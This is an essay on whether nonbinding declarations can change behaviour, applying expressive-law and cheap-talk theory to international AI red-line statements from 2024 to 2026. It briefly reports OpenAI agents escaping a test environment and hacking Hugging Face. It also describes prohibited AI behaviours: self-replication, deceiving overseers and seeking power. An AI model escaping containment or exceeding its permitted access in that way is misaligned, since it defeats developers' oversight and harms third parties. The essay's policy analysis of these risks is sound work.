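# Can nonbinding AI prohibitions change behaviour? Expressive and norm-signalling theories of law and the evidence for them

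## The question and the AI prohibitions it concerns

Expressive theories of law explain how a law can change conduct through its message, apart from any penalty behind it. Legal scholars and economists proposed them because people seem to obey some laws even when they risk almost no punishment for breaking them, which is hard to explain if people weigh only punishments. Common examples are bans on smoking in restaurants and rules that make dog owners clean up after their animals. The fines are small and police officers rarely impose them, yet many people appear to comply. One explanation is that smokers learn from the ban how many others dislike smoke at the table, and that other diners now feel entitled to object. Another is that habits were changing anyway and legislators followed them. Much of the research on the subject tries to tell these two explanations apart, which is difficult.

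A rule's *expressive effect* is the change in behaviour that comes from its message rather than its penalties. Declarations between states usually have no penalties, so they raise more directly the question of whether a message alone can change behaviour. Since March 2024, scientists, campaigners and then heads of government have issued international texts about the most capable AI systems. In some of these texts, the signatories state what such systems must never do, such as copy themselves without permission or help someone design a weapon of mass destruction. None of the texts provides a punishment for a company whose system does one of these things. The question is whether the texts can still change what AI developers do.

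### Sanctions, soft law and red lines

A *sanction* is a penalty that somebody imposes on a rule-breaker because of the breach, such as a fine, a prison term, the loss of a licence or, between states, a trade restriction. A commitment is *binding* if it creates a legal duty, as a treaty does for the states that ratify it, and *nonbinding* if it does not. Whether a commitment is binding is a separate question from whether breaking it leads to a sanction, though people often confuse the two. Many treaties create duties but provide no sanction for a breach, and voters or allies may punish a leader who breaks a nonbinding promise.

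Lawyers use the term *soft law* for international commitments that states write as norms without making them legally binding, such as declarations, codes of conduct and most resolutions of the UN General Assembly. A *nonbinding prohibition* is a public statement that some conduct must not occur, with no legal duty and no penalty. Unlike soft law, the term covers only prohibitions, but it includes those issued by scientists or campaigners as well as by states.

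A *social norm* is a practice, such as queueing, that people follow partly because they share a belief that others follow and approve of it. Norms can exist without laws, and some laws, including many speed limits, have no supporting norm. Much of the expressive theory of law concerns whether publishing a rule can create a norm or reveal an existing one.

An *AI red line* is a stated limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may use them for, that is meant to hold whatever the benefits. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, separates red lines on uses from red lines on behaviours. A ban on generating child sexual abuse material is a limit on use. It applies to the person who would ask for the material, even if the system is technically able to produce it. A limit on behaviour applies to the system's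 design. For example, a red line on help with biological weapons would require the system to refuse every such request, even from users who try to trick it, and would require its developer to demonstrate this before release.

Either type can work only by changing what people do. A declaration that AI systems must not copy themselves has an expressive effect only if engineers, executives, investors or officials change how they build, fund or regulate those systems.

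### The Beijing statement of March 2024

The earliest and most specific of the three texts is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 March 2024. It comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere discuss catastrophic risks from AI. The statement contains five red lines, which the scientists describe as a list to extend at later meetings.

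An AI system should not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", whether by making exact copies or by creating new systems of similar or greater ability. AI systems should also not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The scientists rule out any system that could "consistently" cause its designers or regulators to misjudge how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines. The remaining two prohibitions cover systems that act to increase their own power unduly and systems that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm.

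The exact wording matters because people can react to a breach only if they recognise one. The lines on replication and deception limit what a system is able to do, while the line on power-seeking limits what it does. Under a literal reading, a company crosses the replication line by building a system that *could* copy itself unaided, even if the system never does. The deception line is much narrower than its heading suggests. It covers only systems that can reliably mislead their makers or regulators about the other four dangers, so a chatbot would not breach it merely by lying to a customer.

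Some of the lines are harder to apply than others. The words "substantially", "unduly" and "consistently" all leave developers room to argue. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* contrasts power-seeking with self-replication. A tester can look for self-replication because copying is an identifiable act with an identifiable result. An AI system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task, however, may or may not be "seeking power". The article suggests banning actions that leave the system with substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future, but applying that ban still depends on how one interprets "substantially".

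The statement has no legal force, because it was written by scientists, who cannot bind a state or a company. They did not expect it to work by itself. In an attached roadmap, IDAIS proposed that governments register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and that countries open their markets only to countries whose domestic rules pass an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines. The scientists also asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

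### The Global Call of September 2025

Eighteen months later, two civil-society groups took up the idea. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed at the launch. By the summer of 2026 the campaign listed over 300 people and 90 organisations, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

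A few signatories work at companies that the prohibitions would restrain, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai is among the signatory organisations. A senior employee's signature does not commit the employer, but it gives colleagues and competitors some information about what people in the industry consider unacceptable, the kind of signal expressive theories study.

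The demand is that governments reach an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The call does not specify the red lines. The organisers give examples in the accompanying questions and answers, but say the campaign endorses no specific one because scientists and diplomats would have to settle the definitions. Under forbidden behaviours, their examples include systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them. None of the examples matches the Beijing line on deceiving designers and regulators. The closest is a limit on use, which would prohibit AI systems that pass themselves off as human.

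The deadline also requires only a nonbinding text, issued in the hope that a binding one follows. The organisers describe two ways of meeting it. The General Assembly could start work on a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement that opens negotiations on a treaty.

The scientists in Beijing and the campaigners behind the Global Call both want enforcement eventually, and neither group claims that a declaration is enough. The open question is whether such texts have any effect in the meantime, which could last years.

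### The Call for Control of September 2026

Pressure on governments rose over the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The hack was at least close to the kind of cyberattack that the Beijing scientists' line describes, though it is arguable whether the harm was serious enough to cross that line. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged the countries that host AI development to agree on international red lines and asked, "Where is the action?" (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, The Next Web).

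Two weeks later came the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Alexander Stubb, the president in question, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched it on 21 September. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. Unlike the two earlier texts, this one comes from people who hold national office, and it makes three requests:

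1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

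The statement does not list forbidden behaviours. The closest thing to a prohibition is the sentence "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." A system that copied itself across the internet against its developer's wishes would clearly violate that. But the sentence does not make clear whether it covers the cases a developer is likely to meet first, such as an agent that has permission to write and launch software and launches a copy of itself. The leaders do not define the capability thresholds either. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the statement is not binding and establishes neither a UN agency nor a compulsory testing regime. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that the statement also does not propose outright that companies slow down.

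Reports of who signed differ, mostly because newspapers counted different things. The list on the Finnish president's site at the launch has 22 names. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries:

- In Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain.
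- Elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. The Straits Times gives the same total, counting Singapore, the EU and 19 others. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission. The difference may reflect a new endorsement or a country being counted twice. The launch list is a minimum because the statement stayed open for other leaders to join.

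The absences matter more than the exact count. The Jakarta Post noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories of the Call for Control at launch. The United States and China are home to most of the companies that build frontier models, and President Trump had vowed days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* answer this sort of objection by pointing out that coalitions of middle powers produced the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons, although the largest military powers refused to join. Those treaties were binding, however, and a country that joined the landmine treaty had mines of its own to give up, whereas most signatories of the Call for Control have no frontier developer to restrain.

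### What governments have not yet prohibited

Some of the missing powers signed a later text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which dates from a meeting that President Macron of France hosted on 9 November. The Dutch government's copy lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six states and ten companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives the same figures, and its list omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. India, the United States and China appear on neither list of states. US and Chinese economic officials had discussed a separate channel for AI concerns in September, The Jakarta Post reported.

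The Paris declaration is more detailed than the Call for Control. Its signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating models, publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format and offering whistleblowers confidential channels. The developers also promise, among other things, mechanisms for shutting down their models. The signatories mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and loss of control, which worried the scientists in Beijing, but they treat these as risks to evaluate and manage. The declaration does not identify any result at which a developer must stop. Stanciuc observed that it sets no shared risk limits and reported that CeSIA, one of the two groups behind the Global Call, thinks it is too weak.

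Governments have gone further on uses. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation to prohibit AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The EU's legally binding AI Act bans certain uses. The closest joint text on weapons is probably the G7's Hiroshima process, in which member governments ask organisations not to develop or deploy systems that facilitate terrorism.

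None of these texts prohibits AI systems from copying themselves without human approval or from misleading the people who oversee them. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration opens treaty negotiations, let alone creates the enforceable agreement that campaigners wanted by the end of 2026. The available wording on self-replication and the deception of overseers therefore comes from scientists and campaigners, and governments have so far endorsed only the general idea of human control.

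### Where sceptics and proponents disagree

A sceptic can agree with everything in the Beijing statement and still think it useless. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, took roughly this view of the Call for Control, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that governments could instead enforce the laws they already have. In his view, the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible conduct.

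The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning as a historical success and credits it with establishing a global norm. The declaration is the only nonbinding text on the list, and the rest are treaties. But few scientists have shown any wish to clone a person, so it is unclear whether the declaration restrained anyone.

Behind this quarrel lie three narrower disagreements, and evidence can bear on each of them.

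The first disagreement is about whether nonbinding statements change companies' expectations. A proponent thinks that a company which reads the Beijing statement, or sees a rival's chief scientist sign the Global Call, changes its beliefs about what others will do and what they will condemn. A sceptic replies that everybody already knew that scientists dislike self-copying AI, and that companies learn little from a signature that requires no sacrifice.

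Even if expectations change, conduct may not. An executive may be quite sure that regulators and the public would condemn a system, and release it anyway because a competitor is three months behind. A smoker who refrains in a restaurant gives up a cigarette, but an AI company that holds back a system may lose its position in the market. An incentive of that size could outweigh a small expressive effect.

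The last disagreement is about whether AI developers resemble the people and states that researchers have studied. The evidence comes from students in laboratories, from drivers, voters and smokers, and from governments deciding about weapons and human rights. Frontier developers are a handful of companies that do much of their work out of public view. An expressive effect might be weaker for them because the public can't see a training run and object to it. It might also be stronger because there are so few companies. They watch one another closely and their employees can leave for a rival, so they may need little prompting to settle on a common limit.

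## How law is said to change behaviour by what it says

There are three accounts of how a rule without penalties can change behaviour. The first is a theory of coordination, in which people use the rule to predict what others will do. The suggestion that a few rivals might settle on a common limit with little prompting comes from this theory. In the second account, people learn from the rule about dangers and about other people's opinions. In the third, they are influenced by what they expect others to think of them if they break it.

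### Coordination: who gives way

McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, imagines drivers who have no custom about which side of the road to use. The state tells them to keep left, though everyone knows it never enforces such announcements. A driver who expects the others to keep left will do the same to avoid a head-on crash. The left is no better than the right, but the announcement has made it a *focal point*, an outcome that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged it. Over half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon.

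Few disputes are so easy, because usually each side wants the other to give way. McAdams's main example is a game called Hawk-Dove, or Chicken. Suppose that two drivers edge into a jammed junction. Each can push on (Hawk) or hold back (Dove), and the first number in each cell is Driver A's payoff:

| | B pushes on | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes on** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

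Let *h* be the chance that the other driver pushes on. Pushing on is worth 2(1 − *h*) − *h*, or 2 − 3*h*, and holding back is worth 1 − *h*. The two are equal when *h* is one half. If drivers pushed on more often than that, holding back would be worth more, and if they pushed on less often, pushing on would be. So if nothing distinguishes the drivers, behaviour settles where each pushes on half the time. They clash in a quarter of encounters (½ × ½), and each gets ½ on average.

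Now a bystander steps into the road, waves A on and holds up a palm to B. He has no authority and cannot punish anyone. But B now expects A to go, and going as well would cost B 1, while waiting costs nothing. A expects B to wait, so A gets 2 by going and only 1 by hesitating. Neither can gain by ignoring the bystander, and the clashes stop. B doesn't have to trust the signal completely, since waiting is the better choice as soon as B thinks it more likely than not that A will go. B also obeys despite doing worse than before, with 0 instead of an average of ½. If the bystander favours each driver equally often, both average 1 in the long run, twice what they had. (McAdams makes a clash cost 2 rather than 1, so his unguided players play Hawk only a third of the time. The reasoning is the same.)

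A smoking ban can work like the bystander. A smoker and a nonsmoker at neighbouring tables each want to get their way, but both would hate a confrontation. Once there is a ban, the smoker expects the nonsmoker to insist and so gives way, even if no police officer visits the restaurant.

McAdams's most striking historical case is medieval Iceland, which for several hundred years had courts but no sheriffs or police. A plaintiff who won had to enforce the judgment with the help of his kin. The judgment helped because everyone then knew which side to expect to fight. Allies rallied to the winner more readily, and the loser's friends had an excuse to stay at home. But Rasmusen (2015) points out in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* that anyone could lawfully kill a killer whom the court had found liable and who refused to pay. The case therefore shows that courts can work without punishment by the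 state when private punishment is still possible.

The theory also fails for anyone who does not mind the clash. If a driver's payoff from pushing on against a determined rival were +½ instead of −1, the driver would push on whatever the bystander signalled. University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* reports McAdams's own example of people who are "happy to get in a shouting match" over a cigarette, and his conclusion that the law must rely on sanctions or legitimacy to influence them. The same is true of an AI company that would rather race than wait, even when its rival is also racing.

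### Information about risks and about other people

A rule can also change what people believe about the world, including how risky something is, because legislators may know more together than any citizen knows alone. McAdams and Dhammika Dharmapala built a theory of this kind on the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If each of 101 legislators has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether second-hand smoke is dangerous, and each judges independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A smoker who knew this would have good reason to take a ban seriously as evidence of danger. The result depends heavily on independence, since legislators who all follow the same party leader are hardly better informed than the leader.

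McAdams (2000), in *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law*, applies the idea to opinions: people can infer from a new law how many others approve or disapprove of some conduct. Such information is an *attitude signal*, and a made-up example shows how much it can change a belief. A smoker thinks that either 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the people around her dislike smoke at the table. She considers the two equally likely, so her best estimate is 50 per cent. She also thinks that the legislature would pass a ban with probability 0.8 if the true share were 70 per cent, and with probability 0.2 if it were 30 per cent. The ban passes. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the share is 70 per cent:

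(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Her estimate of the share who disapprove is now 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, which is 62 per cent. If the ban had failed, her estimate would have fallen to 38 per cent by the same arithmetic, so a proposal that lawmakers reject can hurt its supporters' cause.

How far a ban moves the smoker's estimate of how many people object depends on why she thinks laws pass. If she believes a determined lobby could win a ban with probability 0.6 even when only 30 per cent of people object, her estimate rises from 50 to just 53 per cent. If she thinks a ban is equally likely whether few or many people object, her estimate does not move. It also depends on how sure she was beforehand. A smoker who began 95 per cent certain of the lower figure would go from 32 to 37 per cent. The sceptic who says everybody already knew scientists dislike self-copying AI is likewise claiming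 that the companies had little uncertainty for the Beijing statement to remove.

Rasmusen adds that it can be unclear whose attitudes a law reveals. When Congress passes a bill, citizens learn that it had enough political support, but that support may have come from a majority or from a small group that cared intensely. Such a signal can still be informative. He suggests that people learned from the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage how elite opinion had changed, although the judges were not a sample of the public.

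Better information about other people's opinions can change conduct. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) cites research in which Saudi men greatly underestimated how many of the men they knew approved of wives working outside the home. When researchers corrected the mistake, more of the men let their own wives take jobs. The study did not involve a law, so it is evidence that beliefs about others' opinions affect behaviour, but it leaves open whether people draw those beliefs from laws.

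### Social meaning and esteem

The third account explains why smokers might care that others object. Lawrence Lessig, in *The Regulation of Social Meaning* (1995), and Cass Sunstein, in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), argued that law can change what an act conveys about the person who does it. Before a ban, a diner who asks a stranger to put out a cigarette may look fussy, and the smoker looks normal. After the ban, the diner is only mentioning the rule, and the smoker looks inconsiderate. In the economist Robert Cooter's version, officials move a whole population from one stable pattern of behaviour to another by making a pronouncement that is not enforced. According to McAdams, this works only if the officials already have a reputation for predicting what people will do.

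The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have put esteem into a formula. In a slightly simplified form, a person does the right thing when

*v* + *y* + *μΔ* ≥ *c*

where

- *v* is the private motive, how much the person cares about doing right even when nobody is watching;
- *y* is the incentive, such as a subsidy for acting well or a fine for not doing so;
- *μ* is how much the person cares about their image;
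- *Δ* is the gap between honour and stigma, that is, the average private motive of those who act well minus the average of those who do not;
- *c* is the cost of acting well, in money, time or effort.

For someone with *v* = 6, *y* = 1, *μ* = 2 and *c* = 10, the left side is 9 when *Δ* is 1, so she does not act. If *Δ* rises to 2, the left side is 11 and she acts, although her own values and the fine have not changed.

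The gap, *Δ*, depends on how many people already comply. Suppose six people have private motives of 0, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 11. If only the last acts well, the average motive is 11 among those who act well and 4.4 among the rest, so *Δ* is 6.6. If the top three act well, the averages are 8 and 3, and the gap shrinks to 5. If everyone but the first does, the averages are 6.6 and 0, and the gap is 6.6 again. Bénabou and Tirole prove that image pressure follows this U-shape whenever private motives cluster around a single peak. People admire the rare kidney donor and despise the rare thief, but they infer little about anyone from something half the population does. News that compliance is spreading can therefore weaken the pressure to comply when it is spreading from a handful of people to a large minority.

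A nonbinding prohibition leaves *y* at zero, so it has to work through the other terms. It can raise *v* by revealing that an act does more harm than people thought, if they care about that harm, and it can alter *Δ* by revealing what others value. In the model, a known increase in everyone's private motive raises total compliance by as much as an equal increase in the incentive, so lawmakers might prefer a believable message to an expensive subsidy.

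The size of a penalty also conveys information. If lawmakers know that most people already behave well, they can set a mild penalty, and citizens may take its mildness as a sign that others behave well (a harsh penalty can suggest the opposite). But if lawmakers know how harmful an act is and citizens don't, a heavier penalty signals greater danger. A prohibition with no penalty can therefore suggest either that the norm is strong or that the harm is slight. Both readings assume that the lawmakers had a choice. When states leave out a penalty because they could never have agreed on one, outsiders can infer little from its absence.

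Evidence from British local taxes gives the model some support. As Bénabou and Tirole report, Timothy Besley, Anders Jensen and Torsten Persson studied councils in England and Wales, where about 97 per cent of people had been paying. After the government introduced an unpopular poll tax in 1990, evasion jumped to about 15 per cent. The old property-based system returned in 1993, yet evasion was still above its former level in 2009. That fits the idea that evading tax carries less stigma once many people do it. However, this evidence is about how esteem sustains a norm and doesn't test whether a message can create one.

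### Whether law ought to express anything

The claims so far are about cause and effect. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes make a moral claim that is easy to confuse with them. They argue that the state should express the right attitudes towards people and can do wrong by expressing the wrong ones, whatever the consequences. Adler, in *Expressive theories of law*, describes such theories as holding that the meaning of an official act affects whether the act is morally right.

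Racial segregation in American schools shows the difference. On Anderson and Pildes's view, a state that separates children by race expresses contempt for some of its citizens, which is wrong even if the schools are equally good. The Supreme Court's 1954 reasoning, which Rasmusen quotes, relied partly on the causal claim that people understood segregation to mean that black children were inferior, and that the children's motivation to learn suffered as a result. Adler doubts that meaning has moral weight of its own. A sceptic like him can condemn segregation just as strongly, but for its harm and unequal treatment, and would care about the message only for its effects on people. Part of the disagreement was about terminology, since Adler's reply to Anderson and Pildes separates linguistic meaning from other kinds of expression.

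Following Anderson and Pildes, a government could sign a declaration against self-replicating AI because silence would express indifference to the people at risk. Evidence about how AI companies behave could not refute that argument, and the argument gives no reason to expect their behaviour to change.

### Three objections

Frederick Schauer's *The Force of Law* (2015) is the main statement of the view that law changes behaviour mostly through coercion. Schauer thinks people mostly do what they want or what they already believe is right, and that they act otherwise to avoid the consequences. He sees no evidence that people willingly follow a law they consider mistaken. Nadler, in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, accepts this for the hard cases, such as a doctor who believes in assisted suicide but refuses to help a patient die, probably for fear of prosecution. On the smoking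 example, Schauer writes that if smokers comply because they fear other diners, the law is "simply outsourcing its coercive power to private actors".

Nadler replies that if disapproval counts as coercion then so does most of social life, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. McAdams had described the mechanism in similar terms fifteen years before Schauer. In his 2000 article he says that law can exploit "second-party" sanctions, the penalties that people impose on each other, and he never claims that expression matters more than state punishment. Much of this disagreement is therefore about the word "coercion". If colleagues' disapproval stops an engineer from releasing a dangerous system, the declaration that prompted it has had an effect, whether or not the disapproval is called coercion.

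McAdams's own account gives some support to a harder version of the objection. He says that people learn what the law is partly because laws usually carry penalties, and that even an empty threat of punishment helps to set law apart from ordinary speech. People may therefore notice unenforced laws partly because other laws are enforced. A declaration between states would get much less attention this way, because much less of the law between states is enforced.

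In *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*, Eric Posner, who had written on law and social norms in the 1990s, thinks the literature lost momentum partly because its models "seemed to be able to explain too much". In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, one stable outcome has smokers giving way and another has nonsmokers giving way, so a theorist can explain either custom in a restaurant by calling it focal. Game theory can show that an outcome is consistent with rational choice without showing that it had to happen.

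McAdams anticipates some of this in his 2000 article. He calls the experimental support for his claims "indirect and speculative", because the experiments of the time were not about law, and says he wants to define the theory precisely enough for others to test. The theory does rule some things out. An unenforced order to drive on the left should fail where everyone already drives on the right, and a white line should not keep drivers in a lane too narrow for their cars. Posner praises the 2015 book for exploring such limits. His objection is still a good one against explanations constructed after the event, but it is weaker against laboratory tests in which the experimenter chooses the game in advance.

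Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) raises the possibility that law follows custom. Cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over stray animals by their own norms, often without knowing the legal rule. If legislators tend to write down what people already do, laws will match customs without having changed them. Gulati, in *Compliance on the Cheap*, suspects this happened with smoking. Legislatures may have acted only once voters knew the risks so well that members who sided with the tobacco industry would have lost their seats.

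McAdams concedes that conventions arise without law and that an established one is usually more focal than a proclamation. He claims only that law can make people settle on a convention sooner and can sometimes upset an old one. It can upset one by labelling people, which draws their attention to a difference they had not been using. For example, strangers who repeatedly play Hawk-Dove and cannot tell each other apart will keep clashing often. Once they notice a difference, such as who arrived first, they can adopt the rule "insist if you were first, otherwise give way" and stop fighting. McAdams's argument shows that Ellickson's ranchers are compatible with expressive law, but it does not show how often law shapes conventions and how often it follows them.

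### What each mechanism needs

A rule can coordinate behaviour only if people know it and have reason to think that others know it and expect it to guide behaviour. Gulati describes his home town in India, where every driver can read a stop sign but nobody treats it as more than a suggestion. A driver who stopped completely would probably cause an accident. The message must also stand out. McAdams imagines a society choosing between three systems of measurement, each with so many supporters that one more endorsement makes no difference unless it comes from a speaker unlike the rest. Similarly, if several AI declarations list different red lines, none may stand out.

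The parties must also share an interest in avoiding some outcome, and compliance must not be too dangerous for whoever goes first. In McAdams's example of air traffic, all pilots want to avoid collisions, but a pilot who relies on others to follow a voluntary procedure could die if one of them does not. Many would take expensive precautions or stay on the ground, and the state might need penalties to give them enough confidence to fly.

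The information mechanism works only if people believe the source. Gulati therefore predicts that, if McAdams is right about risk, the same antismoking law should have more effect in countries whose governments do good research and resist interest groups. It is harder to be credible about public attitudes than about risk. Rasmusen observes that people who push through a law to show how popular their opinion is tend to overestimate its popularity, and may feel entitled to exaggerate it. Citizens know this, so they discount the law as evidence of what others think.

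Esteem can change a person's behaviour only if they care what the audience thinks. An American law of December 2013 required the government to give Congress thirty days' notice before transferring prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay, but set no penalty for failing to do so. In May 2014 President Obama traded five Taliban prisoners for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, and gave less than a day's notice. He knew what Congress wanted but, on Rasmusen's reading, decided that thirty days' notice would bring more bad publicity than ignoring the law. Who is in the audience also matters. Nadler argues that people take their attitudes largely from the groups they identify with, and that law influences them mainly by changing what those groups value. An AI engineer might care a great deal about other engineers' opinions and hardly at all about a foreign minister's.

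## When costless statements between rivals change what they do

A legislature that bans smoking in restaurants usually gains little by misleading smokers, but rivals can gain by misleading each other. Each of two competing AI companies would like the other to slow down, so when one promises to slow down itself, the promise may be a trick. Economists study such promises as *cheap talk*, meaning statements that speakers can make without giving anything up, that nobody can check at the time and that bind nobody. Most nonbinding declarations fit this description when leaders issue them.

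### How much a biased speaker can reveal

The standard theory of costless statements comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which models a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and a listener who acts on the speaker's report. If the two want slightly different things, the speaker can honestly report only which broad category the truth falls into, and the categories get broader as their interests diverge.

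Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A regulator cannot check the value and will order one day of testing for each point of danger it expects. The developer agrees that more dangerous models need more testing, but it always wants 10 days fewer than a fully informed regulator would order.

The regulator cannot trust an exact number. If it took the number at face value, a developer at 60 would report 50. If it learned to add 10, the developer would report 40, and so on. But suppose the developer can say only "below 70" or "above 70", and the regulator responds with the midpoint of the range, 35 days or 85. A developer at 60 wants 50 days. The low message gives it 15 too few and the high one 35 too many, so it truthfully says "below 70". A developer at 80 wants 70 days, so it also does better with the truth, "above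 70". The vague messages work because the developer wants to lower the number by only 10 days, and a lie would change the response by 50.

The dividing line has to be at 70, because there the developer wants 60 days and is equally unhappy with either order. If the line were at 50, the orders would be 25 and 75 days, and a developer at 55, which wants 45 days, would do better by lying. This developer can honestly report at most two categories. If it wanted only 5 days fewer than the regulator, it could report three, and if it wanted 25 fewer, the regulator would learn nothing from what it said.

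Even when interests coincide, a listener could ignore everything the speaker says, and the speaker would then have no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accept that this is logically consistent but find it absurd between people who share a language. They argue that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

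### A game of restraint

Declarations about AI red lines are mostly about what the speakers intend to do. Suppose that two developers can each restrain themselves, by holding back systems able to copy themselves, or race to build such systems. The first number in each cell is A's payoff:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both restrain, but one that restrains alone gets nothing. Each wants to do the same as the other, unlike the drivers in the Hawk-Dove example, who each wanted to do the opposite.

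Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. Restraint is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least two thirds. If *p* is 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so A races. Suppose the two developers then issue a joint declaration that changes no payoffs but raises A's estimate to 0.7. Restraint is now worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so A restrains, and B does too if its estimate has risen in the same way.

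The statement changed the rivals' behaviour because it raised their estimates above two thirds. A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 would have been a bigger change of opinion but would not have affected what they did.

If the 3 is changed to a 5, a developer who races against a restrained rival gets more than it would from mutual restraint. Racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and restraint is still worth 4*p*. Restraint would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint will race, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, game theory's standard example of two people who are each better off cheating whatever the other does. Farrell and Rabin conclude that talking cannot get selfish players to cooperate here, although they mention experiments with moderate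 stakes in which people seem to want to cooperate if the other person will.

Between these two cases the required confidence rises quickly. If the payoff from racing alone is 3.5, *p* has to reach 0.8, and the declaration that raised it to 0.7 would not be enough. The payoff to a developer that restrains alone matters too. Raising it from 0 to 1 in the original table lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half. A government that wanted restraint might therefore achieve more by protecting companies that hold back, for example with public contracts, than by drafting a better declaration.

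### Aumann's objection

The calculation assumed that the declaration raised each side's confidence in the other. In 1990 the mathematician Robert Aumann gave a reason to doubt this. In the original table, a developer that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to believe its promise of restraint. A developer that means to restrain wants the same. Since both kinds of developer would make the promise, hearing it should not change the rival's mind.

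Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties a credible promise might have. A promise is *self-committing* if the speaker has a reason to keep it once the listener believes it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to eat together and one says "I'm off to the Italian place", the remark has both properties, because she gains nothing by sending her friend to the wrong restaurant. In the original game, a promise of restraint is self-committing, because a developer that expects its rival to restrain gets 4 by restraining and 3 by not restraining, but it is not self-signalling. In the version with a payoff of 5, the promise has neither property.

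Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still do much to bring the players to the better outcome. They cite price-fixing as evidence. When one of two competing firms says "you cut your output, and I'll cut mine", the offer is also not self-signalling, because each firm would profit from the other's restraint whatever it planned to do itself. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking to each other about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law.

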